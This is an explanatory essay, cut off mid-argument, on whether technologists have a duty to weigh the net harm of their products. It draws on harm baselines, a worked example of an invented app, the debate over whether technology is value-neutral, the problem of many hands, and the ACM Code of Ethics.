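# Whether technologists must weigh the net harm of what they build

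## What a technology's net effect is

Critics, lawmakers and colleagues often tell the makers of widely used technology to ask whether it does more harm than good. A *maker* here is anyone who designs, builds, funds or launches a technology, whether an engineer, a designer, a founder or a company. Philosophers disagree about whether makers have a duty to ask, economists and psychologists try to measure the net effect of particular products, and the law requires some companies to weigh harm. Most of the evidence concerns social media and the internet, because researchers have measured their effects most closely.

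A founder usually faces the question after launch, when a product pleases most of its users but evidence emerges that it hurts some people. Adam Mosseri, the head of the photo-sharing app Instagram, faced it in 2021, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that internal research at Facebook, Instagram's parent company, had found that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In an interview partly transcribed in Mediaite's *Instagram Head Stands By 'Less than Perfect' Metaphor Defending App*, the podcast host Peter Kafka asked whether the company should consider restricting or withdrawing the product. Mosseri answered that anything people use at scale has good and bad outcomes. Car crashes kill people, he said, but cars "create way more value in the world than they destroy", and social media is similar. Tony Fadell, who led the hardware design of the iPhone,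 is less sure about his own product. He told Markoff (2017), in *Computing for the Whole World*, that he wakes in cold sweats over what the phone has done to society, and wonders whether people will come to class it with the telephone or with nuclear weapons.

Mosseri's claim was about *net effect*, which is all the benefits of a technology minus all its harms, compared with a stated alternative. He compared the deaths with an alternative (more people die "than would otherwise") but did not say what he was comparing the value with. Whether cars are worth it depends on whether the alternative is the same cities without cars or cities built around trains.

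### Harm, benefit and baseline

Harm is usually defined by comparison. For Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for that person, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone. A *benefit* is the reverse. The definition includes "on the whole" because one act often harms a person in some ways and benefits them in others. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) gives the example of a parent who uses moderate force on a child resisting a vaccination, which harms the child in one respect but probably not all things considered. Similarly, a teenager may lose sleep to an app and find her closest friends through it, and an honest account of her case has to include both.

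"Than they would otherwise have gone" introduces the *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the world that contains the technology. Life before the launch, the obvious candidate, quite easily gives the wrong answer. Eggleston borrows a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which a doctor treats a terminally ill patient whose suffering is growing. The best treatment leaves the patient worse off than before, though better off than the untreated illness would have. A before-and-after comparison implies that the doctor harmed the patient, which is plainly wrong. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison against such cases and distinguishes it from the view that being badly off is itself a harm, whatever the alternative. For products, the comparison also has a practical weakness, since it attributes to the app everything else that changed in the same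 years.

A product can affect people who had no part in the choice to use or sell it. Such an effect, good or bad, is called an *externality*. Beard and Longstaff's *Ethical by Design*, a set of design principles from the Ethics Centre in Australia, gives the example of the mobile game Pokémon Go. In 2016 the game sent crowds of players to real landmarks, where they disrupted traffic, businesses and religious services. Owners could opt out only by sending in proof of ownership, photographs and map coordinates, so the work fell on people who had never asked to be included.

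### One invented app

Suppose a founder launches an app. A million users gain 10 units of wellbeing each, another 50,000 users lose 100 units each, and bystanders lose 3 million units between them. (A unit is whatever common measure of wellbeing one is prepared to accept, and finding one is a large part of the difficulty.) The sum is short:

10 million − 5 million − 3 million = +2 million

The app does more good than harm on these figures. Reaching that answer involved several choices, most of which could reasonably have been made differently.

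A technology's estimated net effect depends on who is counted. Berkun (2005), in *Good, Evil and Technology*, offers makers a quick estimate that multiplies a technology's worth to one person by its number of users. A defibrillator worth 100 to each of 1,000 users scores 100,000, and a pizza-ordering site worth 1 to each of 50,000 scores 50,000. The average user of the invented app gains a little under 5 units, so multiplying by 1,050,000 users gives plus 5 million. This total leaves out bystanders and doesn't show that 50,000 people are having a bad time. Berkun himself warns that toolmakers like to take credit for the good their tools do while ignoring the bad.

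Governments also limit whose gains and losses they count. HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), defines social value broadly enough to include health, justice, security and the environment, but only as value to UK residents. If all the app's users lived in Britain and all the bystanders lived abroad, an appraiser using that definition would also report plus 5 million.

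The net effect also depends on how much weight each unit gets. Each unhappy user loses ten times what a happy user gains, and many people think a loss that large matters more than the same number of units spread across many small pleasures. The app's gains are 10 million units and its harms 8 million, so the total is negative for anyone who gives a unit of harm more than 1.25 times the weight of a unit of benefit. The 2026 Green Book leaves room for such judgments. As London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains, no single headline figure decides value for money, and appraisers must also consider risk, distribution and effects they can't price.

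The net effect also depends on the period counted. Suppose the figures describe the first year, and in the second the novelty wears off, so the million users gain only 5 units each while the losses repeat. The second year comes to minus 3 million and the two years together to minus 1 million. Economists often give later effects less weight than earlier ones, which they call discounting. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* recommends it as a way to put costs and benefits from different years on a consistent footing, by multiplying each year's figure by a set factor. A founder who multiplied second-year effects by anything below two-thirds would still find a net benefit. That would be a very steep discount for a single year, but a founder who looks only at the launch quarter in effect multiplies everything after it by zero. Professionals also disagree about the period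 to cover. The Green Book used to tie it to the useful life of the assets, and now starts the count in the first year with social costs or benefits. A notice to British transport appraisers, *Forthcoming change*, points out that this differs from their established practice.

#### The rival product

The choice of baseline affects the result most. The figure of plus 2 million rests on the assumption that nothing like the app would have existed without it. Suppose instead that the app took the place of a rival product that was about to be released and would have produced plus 4 million. The difference the founder made is then 2 million minus 4 million, or minus 2 million. The app does good on balance, even though the decision to launch it made things worse.

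The central question in the British government's Green Book, as quoted in the magazine Prospect, is what an intervention's net value to society is "compared to continuing with business as usual". In a market, business as usual presumably includes what competitors are about to do, which would favour the figure of minus 2 million. Beard and Longstaff also include the useful thing that a technology's makers would otherwise have built, because time spent on one technology can't be spent on another.

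Philosophers have tried, with little success, to find one baseline that is right for every case. The seemingly natural baseline of doing nothing gives a questionable result in another of Norcross's cases, which Eggleston retells. A visitor faces a hundred buttons that control a stranger's pain. If she presses none, the stranger suffers the maximum; button 99 brings slightly less, and button 0 brings no pain at all. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she has helped the stranger, which Norcross finds absurd because she could have pressed 0. (Eggleston disputes Norcross's verdict and defends the ordinary notion of harm.) A company that knows how to remove nearly all of a harm but removes only one percent of it is in the visitor's position.

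Comparing the act with whatever the person would most likely have done instead is worse still, as both philosophers accept. It makes the actions of people with bad characters look better than they are. A founder who had been planning a much more addictive product would count as a benefactor for launching one that was still addictive, but less so.

Norcross concludes that no baseline is the true one and that the conversational context determines which one applies. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truthfully call an act harmful on Monday and truthfully deny it on Tuesday without having learned anything new. Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* is more useful for makers. Thieme holds that a situation raises particular questions and that only some alternatives are relevant to them. Something similar seems right for the app. A founder deciding whether to launch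 needs to know what will happen if they don't, including what the rival will do, while a legislator deciding whether to allow such apps needs to compare a world with them to one without them.

If the rival's app would have hurt the 50,000 unhappy users just as badly, they are no worse off than they would have been without the founder's app, so under Hanna's definition the founder has not harmed them. Few people would accept that as a defence. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, it has led some of them to suggest abandoning the notion of harm altogether. Immerman thinks a version of the comparative definition can still be defended.

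#### Feature, product or whole technology

Suppose that most of the misery comes from one feature, a public count of how many people approve of each post. Without it, the million users would gain 9 units each instead of 10, only 10,000 users would lose 100 each, and the bystanders would still lose 3 million in total. The app's net effect would then be plus 5 million instead of plus 2 million. The feature's own effect is therefore minus 3 million, and a founder can't justify it by pointing to the net benefit of the whole product.

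Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, describes helping to create the Like button as a young engineer at Facebook, hoping it would connect friends. He now thinks it became a tool for capturing attention and driving unhealthy comparisons because addiction was more profitable than connection. In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 American states over harm to young users. The terms leave Facebook and Instagram running but change some features for minors. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the changes include a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts.

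The net effect can also change when the question is about a whole category of products instead of one. If ten firms offer nearly identical apps, and the users of any one that closed would simply move to the other nine, each app makes almost no difference on its own, though the ten together may do a great deal of good or harm. Fadell's worry is about smartphones in general, and an estimate of what one model added to the market wouldn't address it.

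### Judging before the outcome

A maker has to decide whether to launch before any of these numbers exist. The *expected value* of a launch is the sum of its possible net effects, each multiplied by its probability. If the app has a 90 percent chance of a net effect of plus 2 million and a 10 percent chance of minus 30 million, perhaps through a leak of private messages, the expected value is minus 1.2 million, even though the app will most likely do good.

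A founder can therefore judge well and be unlucky, and if the danger was always rare, a product's success so far is weak evidence that launching it was sensible.

### Three duties

A technology's net effect can't settle everything, because people confuse three duties: a duty not to cause wrongful harm, a duty to weigh harms and benefits, and a duty to act on the result. Mosseri's answer to Kafka treated the net effect as if it settled the matter.

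Not all harm is wrongful. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is worse off but has not been wronged. People disagree about what makes a harm wrongful, but hardly anyone thinks that a net benefit is enough to excuse it. Beard and Longstaff, who ask that every technology have a net benefit, allow unavoidable harms only if the maker also intends only the good, does not use the harm as the means to it, does not choose means that are wrong in themselves, and has reduced the harm as far as possible without undermining the good. So if the invented app earns its money by wearing down its 50,000 unhappiest users, the pleasure of the other million does not excuse it. Conversely, the founder who displaced a better rival left the world 2 million units worse off but may not have wronged anyone.

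The *duty to weigh* is a duty to find out and judge the likely benefits and harms of what one builds. A maker can fulfil it and still reach the wrong answer, or ignore it and happen to build something that does no net harm. Beard and Longstaff make the duty fairly concrete. They say designers should ask what would happen if people used the product at a far greater scale than planned and how it would affect people who don't use it, and should build in a way to tell when, and how much, it is doing harm.

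The *duty to act on the result* is a further duty to change, limit or abandon a product that one has judged harmful. Beard and Longstaff say that designers who discover unforeseen harm must address it as quickly as they can, by updating or recalling the product. They say designers who can no longer look after a product must hand it to someone capable or, failing that, warn its users or shut it down, as lifeguards do with a beach they can't patrol. Kafka was asking about this duty. He then mentioned seat belts and air bags, which governments required of carmakers even though most people thought cars were well worth having. Mosseri agreed that social media needed regulation too, but warned that it could cause more problems.

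The duty to weigh a technology's net harm and the duty to act on the result can also fall on different people. A junior engineer may be the first to see that a feature does damage but have no power to remove it, while the executives who could remove it have never looked at its effects. Almost everyone accepts that makers must not cause wrongful harm. The claim that they must also weigh net harm and act on what they find is more contentious and needs an argument.

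## The argument for a duty to weigh net harm

A farmer who wants to burn stubble beside a road ought to check the wind first. The smoke could blind drivers, a glance at the trees will show which way it will drift, the farmer can wait for a better day, and nobody else is checking. Together these facts create a duty to find out, whether or not it turns out that the field should burn. The case for a duty to weigh puts makers in the farmer's place:

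1. Makers contribute to serious effects, good and bad, on other people.
2. Reasonable inquiry would tell them something about those effects.
3. They can act on what they learn.
4. Nobody else is so placed that makers may leave the inquiry to them.

Therefore makers ought to inquire.

The conclusion relies on an ordinary moral rule that anyone in the farmer's position ought to look. Few people reject this rule, so the argument depends on whether makers are in that position. A farmer with no road or neighbour for miles has nothing to check, and looking at the trees won't help one whose fire is already out of control. If the district employs a competent warden who reads the wind for every farm, the farmer can rely on the warden's reading.

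The argument covers good effects as well as bad because the net effect depends on both. In practice, makers usually study the benefits without being told to, since the benefits are what they sell, so the duty mostly adds a requirement to study the harms.

### From inquiring to refraining

Suppose the founder of the invented app inquires and learns that the two-year total will be minus 1 million once the novelty has worn off. The founder must close the app only if several other things are also true. The figures would have to use the right baseline. There would have to be no smaller remedy, and there may well be one, since removing the public count of approvals improved the first year's total by 3 million. Closing the app would have to spare people the harm, or running it would have to be wrong even if a rival would replace it at once, which is a separate dispute. The loss to the staff and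 to the million users who enjoy the app would have to be too small to excuse the founder from closing it. And it would have to be wrong to leave the world worse off on balance even without wronging anyone in particular, which many people deny.

Someone who rejects all of these premises can still hold that the founder should have weighed the net harm. A duty to weigh is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to refrain, and some common objections to it apply only to the duty to refrain.

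### Tools and their users

Many engineers would reject the claim that makers contribute to the effects. They say that tools are neutral and that people who do harm with a tool are the ones to blame. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, gave this *value-neutrality thesis* an exact form in order to attack it. On Morrow's version, a new technology can have bad consequences on balance only if people have vicious preferences that affect how they use it, or if users with decent preferences act in ignorance. Likewise, it can have good consequences on balance only if people have decent preferences that affect how they use it, or if users with vicious preferences act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if a person deserves condemnation merely for having it, as with a wish to see innocent people hurt. All other preferences are minimally decent, including the impatient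 or weak-willed ones that lead people to break diets.

The reasoning behind the thesis is that an invention changes nothing until somebody uses it or reacts to the chance that somebody will. If the result is bad and the user knew it would be, the user wanted something bad and so has a vicious preference. If the user didn't know, ignorance explains the harm, as it may have done with thalidomide, the anti-nausea drug whose side effects greatly outweighed its benefits. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the technology is, so it applies to gas chambers as much as to umbrellas.

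Even if the thesis were true, it would not excuse makers from inquiring into harm. A drug's maker can find out about side effects far more easily than a patient can, so users' ignorance gives the maker a reason to look. Someone who expects cruel customers also has reason to think about them before selling. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, considers the reply that engineers should refuse to build what they expect others to use for evil, even if the thing itself is neutral. Miller accepts that this expectation gives them some reason to refuse, though a weaker one than if the thing itself were evil. Still, the thesis would greatly weaken the argument, because makers could treat the harm as chiefly somebody else's doing.

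The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the most thorough defence of neutrality, though he makes the slightly different claim that technological artefacts do not contain values. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people would be able to identify those values empirically, and that they can't. Pitt imagines the drawings for a road bridge and asks where the value appears on them. A double-headed arrow gives the height, but the drawings are full of other numbers. The finished bridge has bricks and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He accepts that every artefact reflects the priorities of the people who made decisions about it, but considers this trivial because the same is true of everything else people decide.

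The bridge example draws on Winner (1986), *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which describes some two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Citing a biography of Robert Moses, the official who had them built, Winner reported that Moses wanted to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and black passengers who might have ridden to the beach. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, holds that the story is counterfactual. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that, strictly, Pitt's claim that artefacts can never contain values still fails, because one merely possible example is enough to refute it. Joerges's objection does matter to anyone who cites the bridges as evidence of what technology has actually done.

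Under Miller's rule, an artefact embodies a value if one of its features serves a moral or political purpose and nothing else reasonably justifies that feature. The bars that divide some city benches into single seats, and so stop homeless people from lying down, meet this test. Heyndels finds Miller's criticisms of Pitt unconvincing but also rejects neutrality, because describing a bridge as bricks and pavement leaves out that somebody made it to do something. Investigators can discover what an artefact is for, much as biologists discover functions in living things, and finding its functions also reveals its values.

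The duty to weigh doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because the premise concerns effects, and a bridge with no values in it would stop a twelve-foot bus just as well. Pitt's real worry seems to be that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine for what they chose to do. Under the argument for a duty to weigh, only people are responsible, and they include those who designed the machine as well as those who used it.

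Winner's broader reply to the neutral-tool view is that a design can have consequences regardless of whether anyone uses it well or badly. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards, supports this better than his more famous example of the bridges. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the crop increased substantially. By the late 1970s, on one estimate, mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the case cleared the developers of any desire to concentrate the industry, and the growers who bought the machine presumably just wanted to pick tomatoes cheaply. Winner's figures don't establish a net loss,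 since some people benefited from the cheaper harvest, but they do show serious effects on other people, even though nobody involved seems to have meant harm.

Morrow explains that such things happen because an invention reduces the money, time, effort or discomfort needed to reach some goal. A microwave oven makes it easier to get a hot meal. The internet makes it emotionally easier to move far from one's family, and also to say hurtful things to strangers. People tend to do more of whatever has become easier or cheaper, even though their preferences haven't changed. In the tomato fields, the harvester let large growers sell for less, the market price dropped, and a small grower then had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same hundred dollars.

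Cheaper options can leave everyone worse off. Morrow's main example is fishing, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Ten boats share a bay, and each earns 10 a year with traditional gear. Someone starts selling a powerful new net. A boat with the net earns 6 more from the extra fish, but its extra catch reduces the stock and costs every boat in the bay 1, including the boat that took it.

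| Boats using the net | Income of a boat with the net | Income of a boat without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | – |

A skipper earns 5 more by using the net, whatever the others do, so all ten use it and each earns 6 instead of 10. Once more than six boats have the net, even its users earn less than they did before it, but no skipper gains by giving it up. A skipper who went back to the old gear alone would drop from 6 to 1. Economists call this a *collective action problem*: each person does what is best given what the others are doing, but the result is worse for everyone than if they had all acted differently. The skippers would make the same choice even if they all knew these figures.

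A defender of neutrality can still call the skippers vicious for refusing to make sacrifices for the common good. Morrow replies first that morality leaves people some room to look after themselves and those close to them. Few of us would condemn a skipper for refusing to fall from 6 to 1 so that nine others could rise from 6 to 7. The case for restraint may be weaker still in a real fishery, because if the other boats have already pushed the catch past what the stock can bear, one boat's sacrifice saves nothing. His second reply is that even if limited selfishness is a vice, nearly everyone has it, so blaming it is like blaming the human body's susceptibility for the harm done by a toxic insecticide.

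In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher objects that knowledge makes a difference, and that a skipper who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some censure. That seems right, but it doesn't make the net maker any less responsible, since the maker could also have understood the problem before selling ten nets.

Television, another of Morrow's examples, is closer to an app. It made an evening at home much more rewarding in the moment. Most people discount later benefits steeply, so many chose television over things that would have done them more good in the long run, such as learning an instrument or going to a community meeting. The effect reinforces itself, because the more neighbours stay in, the less there is to go out for. Morrow adds that users needn't be harmed at all. In a competitive market it is arguably decent to put one's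 own interests first even if this does others some harm, and if that harm exceeds the gain, decent users produce a net loss. Externalities often arise this way. Danaher notes that the mechanism can also do good, since cheaper monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.

### Finding out and acting

Morrow does not conclude that inventors must weigh the effects of what they invent. One reason is that those effects are hard to predict. An inventor would need to know what people want, how the invention will change their behavior far into the future, and how it will interact with inventions that nobody has thought of yet, so trying to do a cost-benefit analysis may be futile.

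The argument needs only the premise that inquiry would tell makers *something*. Makers often choose between designs, and Morrow thinks they can frequently compare designs even when they can't predict a technology's whole effect. For example, if an online service with information about political candidates takes time or expertise to use, the average voter will ignore it, but well-funded groups looking for candidates to support or oppose will still use it. An easier version would serve ordinary voters too. A designer can work this out by thinking it through. Inquiry gets easier after launch, as Facebook's internal research on Instagram showed.

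Inquiry can be worth a great deal even when it is unreliable. The launch with a 10 percent chance of losing 30 million through a leak of private messages had a negative expected value, so a founder who knew no more than that should not launch, and would end up with zero. If a security audit could tell for certain whether the messages would leak, the founder would launch only in the safe case, and the expected value would rise to 1.8 million (0.9 × 2 million). An audit that caught only half of the dangerous cases would still raise it to 300,000 (1.8 million, less the 5 percent chance of losing 30 million). In this example, a founder who doesn't investigate either gives up a launch that would probably be good or risks a bad one.

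The premise that makers can act on what they learn is clearly true of some makers and doubtful for others. Winner distinguishes the choice of whether to have a technology from the choice of its features and arrangement. Most employees have no say in whether a product exists, but many have some influence on its features, which can matter as much as whether the product exists. Winner says that adding electronic sorters to the tomato harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming.

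Someone with no influence over the design can still report what they find. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) obliges its members to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm, and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) instead define "technologists" by their power to act, as the people and institutions who can decide how a technology is designed, built, paid for, run or released. Their definition includes investors and policymakers but excludes an engineer whom nobody consults.

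Miller's main reason for taking values in technology seriously is that physical things outlast their builders' opinions. Making the New York subway fully accessible now would mean digging much of it up and moving water, electricity and communications lines, though its builders could have designed it to be accessible from the start. People who can inquire into a technology's effects before it is built therefore have more power to act than anyone will have later.

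### Many hands and the division of moral labour

The premise that makers may not leave the inquiry to others is the hardest to defend. Many people might have had a part in adding the public count of approvals to the invented app. A designer sketched it, an engineer wrote the code, an analyst reported that it made people post more, and a manager approved it. An executive had set the target they were all trying to meet. Investors paid for the work, and users gave or withheld the approvals. Together these people made 40,000 more users miserable, and each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without the others. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for what many people brought about together.

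The problem of many hands mostly concerns blame after the event. Before anything goes wrong, a company can give somebody the duty to inquire. If it doesn't, the arrangement that spreads the blame will probably spread the inquiry too, until nobody does it because everyone assumes somebody else has. So the problem is a good reason to name the person who must inquire, and the people who run the company can do that.

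Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, complains that the recent movement for ethics in the technology industry has had a "myopic focus on individual engineers" and on design, while corporate incentives have not changed. If the executive's target produced the count of approvals, training the engineer in ethics will do little to change it.

A more respectable reason for leaving the inquiry to others is that it is their job. Rip (2014), in *The past and future of RRI*, a history of the idea of responsible research and innovation, calls this a *division of moral labour*. Rip borrows Ravetz's wry summary of the usual arrangement, in which scientists get the credit for penicillin while society is blamed for the atomic bomb. That sounds self-serving, but Rip sees that it might also be a sensible way to share the work, in which scientists meet their obligations by producing knowledge while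 people who are better qualified, or more at risk, look after the social and ethical side. Industrialists have long made a similar argument, that firms must pursue profit to survive and governments should deal with the side effects. Rip suggests asking whether any such division is a good one instead of taking it for granted.

Technologists can turn to institutions for help in weighing harm. In 2013 two researchers reported a new botulinum toxin for which no antitoxin existed, and the journal printed their paper without the DNA sequence after the researchers had consulted several American government agencies. Rip compares them with the mathematician Tartaglia, who in 1531 worked out a theory of where a cannonball would land. Tartaglia burned his papers because perfecting the art would hurt fellow Christians, then published after all when the Turks threatened Vienna and northern Italy. He had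 to decide alone, whereas the toxin researchers had agencies to turn to, and Rip observes that nobody spoke of the researchers' own responsibility. Even so, the researchers had to take what they knew to the agencies, because officials cannot assess an unpublished sequence that nobody has disclosed.

A maker can fairly leave the weighing to someone else if there is someone who knows enough, can act on the answer, and is trying to do the job. Much of the time at least one of these conditions fails. Rip points out that codes of conduct often assume civic groups will hold companies to account, when such groups may lack the time or the will, and early on it is hard for anyone to tell whether a warning is significant. Facebook's research on Instagram reached the public only through a newspaper.

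Miller gives the extreme example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who was not trying to weigh harm at all. Technicians had left the moral questions to people like Speer, who wrote after the war that he had exploited their "often blind devotion" to their tasks.

So makers may not assume that someone else is doing the inquiry. They may hand it over if they have good grounds to think the other person will do it properly, and their remaining duty is then to tell that person what they know.

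### Unelected engineers

Someone could accept all four premises and still dislike the conclusion, because engineers and founders are unelected and their skill with software gives them no authority to decide what is good for society. Green describes a related problem in which nearly everyone in the industry now favours "ethics", so the dispute is over what the word covers and who defines it, and companies can call themselves ethical without substantially changing what they do.

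This objection is fair against engineers who would settle contested questions in private and impose the answers, but it is much weaker against asking about harm. A founder who launches without asking still makes the decision for society, but with less information. Morrow's service for voters is a good example, because the hard-to-use version gives more power to organised interests, the easy one gives more to ordinary people, and somebody at the company has to pick.

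Public officials don't always weigh net harm either, even when the job falls to them. Rip quotes Philip Bond, an American Under-Secretary of Commerce, who argued in 2004 that nanotechnology's potential was so great that any attempt to halt it would be unethical. Rip objects that people who make such promises don't explain why the promised world is better than other possible ones.

The objection does support openness about the judgments that expertise can't settle. A data scientist may be able to estimate how much the app's unhappy users lose, but technical skill can't determine how much more those losses should count than other people's gains. A founder who makes that judgment, even silently, owes other people a chance to see it and disagree. ACM asks for something similar in general terms by requiring its members to give objective and credible evaluations to users and the public as well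 as to their employers.

### How much the duty demands

Another worry is that the duty is too heavy. Lawyers for farm workers sued the University of California over its agricultural machines, including the tomato harvester, and asked a court to stop it from spending tax money on projects that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their charges "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". Morrow similarly worries that no reasonable engineer would develop anything new if society might punish her for misuses she could not have imagined.

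Both complaints are about something stronger than a duty to inquire. The plaintiffs wanted an injunction, and Morrow is thinking of penalties for bad outcomes. A university that had to study who would gain or lose from a harvester could still have built one, and perhaps a cheaper model for small farms. But inquiry also takes time and money, and the objection would be right if every student with a weekend project had to do a social impact study.

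A sensible duty grows with the number of users. A perfect audit of the invented app was worth up to 1.8 million units because the app had about a million users. With a thousandth as many users and the same odds, the audit would be worth up to 1,800, though the auditor would have roughly the same code to read. If the audit takes the equivalent of 5,000 units of work, a large company with the first app should do it, but a student with the second should not. The duty also grows with knowledge, since a maker who has received complaints about self-harm can't claim to be as ignorant of the risk as one who has received none. It grows with power too, because an executive can remove a feature that a junior engineer can only object to.

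ACM's code of ethics includes some of this. Leaders carry a heightened responsibility, and when a system becomes part of society's infrastructure, the organisation behind it must track how widely people have adopted it, because its obligations are likely to change as adoption does. A photo app would therefore call for a different amount of care with a billion users than with a few hundred, even if its software had not changed.

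It is an open question how much of a burden is too much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who face the same difficulty in arguing that technologists should share the benefits of what they build, think the burden on a technologist matters mainly in proportion to what it achieves for others. They acknowledge a rival view that the absolute burden on a person always counts, however much others gain. The choice between these views hardly affects whether a big company should look into harm, because the research would be a small burden on it by either standard. The choice does matter for a lone engineer, who might lose a career by insisting on research that would help millions of people a little.

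In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that duty grows with power. He held that older moral rules dealt with neighbours and the near future because most acts reached no further. Modern technology affects people not yet born and the natural world they will live in, so moral responsibility has to extend as far as the effects do. Finding out about distant effects then becomes a duty in its own right, whereas earlier moralists could leave it to common sense. Jonas also thought people's ability to foresee effects would lag behind their power to cause them. He therefore concluded that when the future of humanity is at stake, a serious forecast of disaster should count for more than an equally serious forecast of bliss.

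Gabriel and Kasirzadeh take up the first part of Jonas's argument, that the power of technology calls for an ethics on the same scale. His preference for gloomy forecasts is more open to dispute. As Bond would have said, declining to build things also harms people, and few products put humanity at risk. For an ordinary app, Jonas's rule might justify giving harm somewhat more weight than benefit, but it would be a poor reason to ignore the benefit.

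### What the ACM Code requires

The 2018 ACM Code contains a working version of the duty, though it differs noticeably from a demand to calculate net effects. Under Principle 1.2, members must avoid harm, which the Code defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". They must start by carefully considering the possible effects of their decisions on everyone affected. If a system causes unintended harm, the people responsible must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. If the harm is deliberate, they must ensure it is ethically justified. In both cases they must minimize the harm.

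Under ACM's Principle 2.5, members must thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks, and take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently as it changes in use or not deploy it. This is stricter than Morrow's view that the difficulty of prediction may make cost-benefit analysis futile.

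Neither principle requires members to add up the benefits and subtract the harms. The founder of the invented app could not satisfy principle 1.2 by reporting a first-year total of plus 2 million. They would have to ask what was happening to the 50,000 unhappy users and reduce their losses. Keeping the public count would be hard to justify, because removing it would spare 40,000 of those users and leave each contented user 1 unit worse off. A harmless app that pushed out a far better one would make the world worse on balance without breaching either principle.

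ACM illustrates deliberate harm with a fictional case. A hosting company refuses to remove customers who spread malicious software, so a team of security specialists builds a worm to destroy those customers' services. Because the team intends this harm, it must justify it, and it can do so by pointing to the people the malicious services are hurting. It must also confine the worm to the hosting company's systems and take precautions to protect honest customers' data. The benefit justifies only the harm to the malicious customers, so the team could not destroy honest customers' shops merely because the total benefit outweighed the total harm.

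This approach is easier to follow than a calculation of net effect, because a team can identify and reduce a harm without knowing the value of everything else the product does. It still requires some attention to benefits. The surest way to minimise a system's harm is not to build it, and ACM does say, in a passage on security, that this may be the best option when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. But nobody reads principle 1.2 as a ban on every system that might hurt someone. "Minimise" has to mean something like "reduce as far as you can without losing what makes the thing worth having", and people can't apply that without some idea of what the thing is worth. The Code states that it is not an algorithm and leaves this to their judgment. It binds only ACM's members, and whether reading it changes anyone's decisions is a separate, empirical question.

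### Benefits that makers withhold

Makers may owe people outside the company more than avoiding harm. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under the drapes while they worked, and forceps became standard practice only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated a similar device in 1723. When the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use both stories to support the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, whoever invented them.

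They base it on five arguments, about human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. From these they derive special responsibilities for technologists. Advanced technology gives its makers abilities that nobody else has. Technologists can sometimes help where governments and others have failed to act. They also profit from a scientific practice that generations of other people built for common ends, so fairness requires them to give something back. This last ground is new to the argument because it applies even to makers who have never harmed anyone.

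Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's second ground also strengthens the case against leaving the inquiry to others. They hold that when the people primarily responsible for meeting an important claim fail to do so, responsibility passes to those most able to help. The same seems to apply to finding out about harm. If a regulator is supposed to study an app's effects on children but has neither the staff nor the data, the company that has both inherits at least part of the job.

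The claim also widens what a maker has to weigh. Compared with a world without forceps, the Chamberlens' forceps presumably did far more good than harm. But that comparison leaves out the women who could have been saved if the family had not kept the instrument secret. Counting them means comparing what the Chamberlens did with what they could easily have done, as with the visitor who pressed button 99.

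Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh are mainly concerned with artificial intelligence, and they limit the claim to technologies that are both transformative and enormously valuable. A photo-sharing app probably doesn't qualify. They also say little about harm, since they treat controlling the risks as a separate matter from sharing the benefits. Opponents can reply that giving away a valuable invention, as Volvo did, is generous but not a duty. Volvo's generosity is hard to match, however, since by current estimates the modern seat belt has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone. But a maker who never asks what a design could do for people outside its own market can't know whether it has something similar.

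## "If I don't build it, someone else will"

A maker can conclude that a product does net harm and build it anyway because a rival would otherwise build much the same thing. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made this argument about weapons in July 2002, saying that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' essay *If I don’t do it somebody else will* opens with his remark and rejects the reasoning.

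In full, the argument is:

1. If the maker refuses, somebody else will build the product, and it will do just as much harm.
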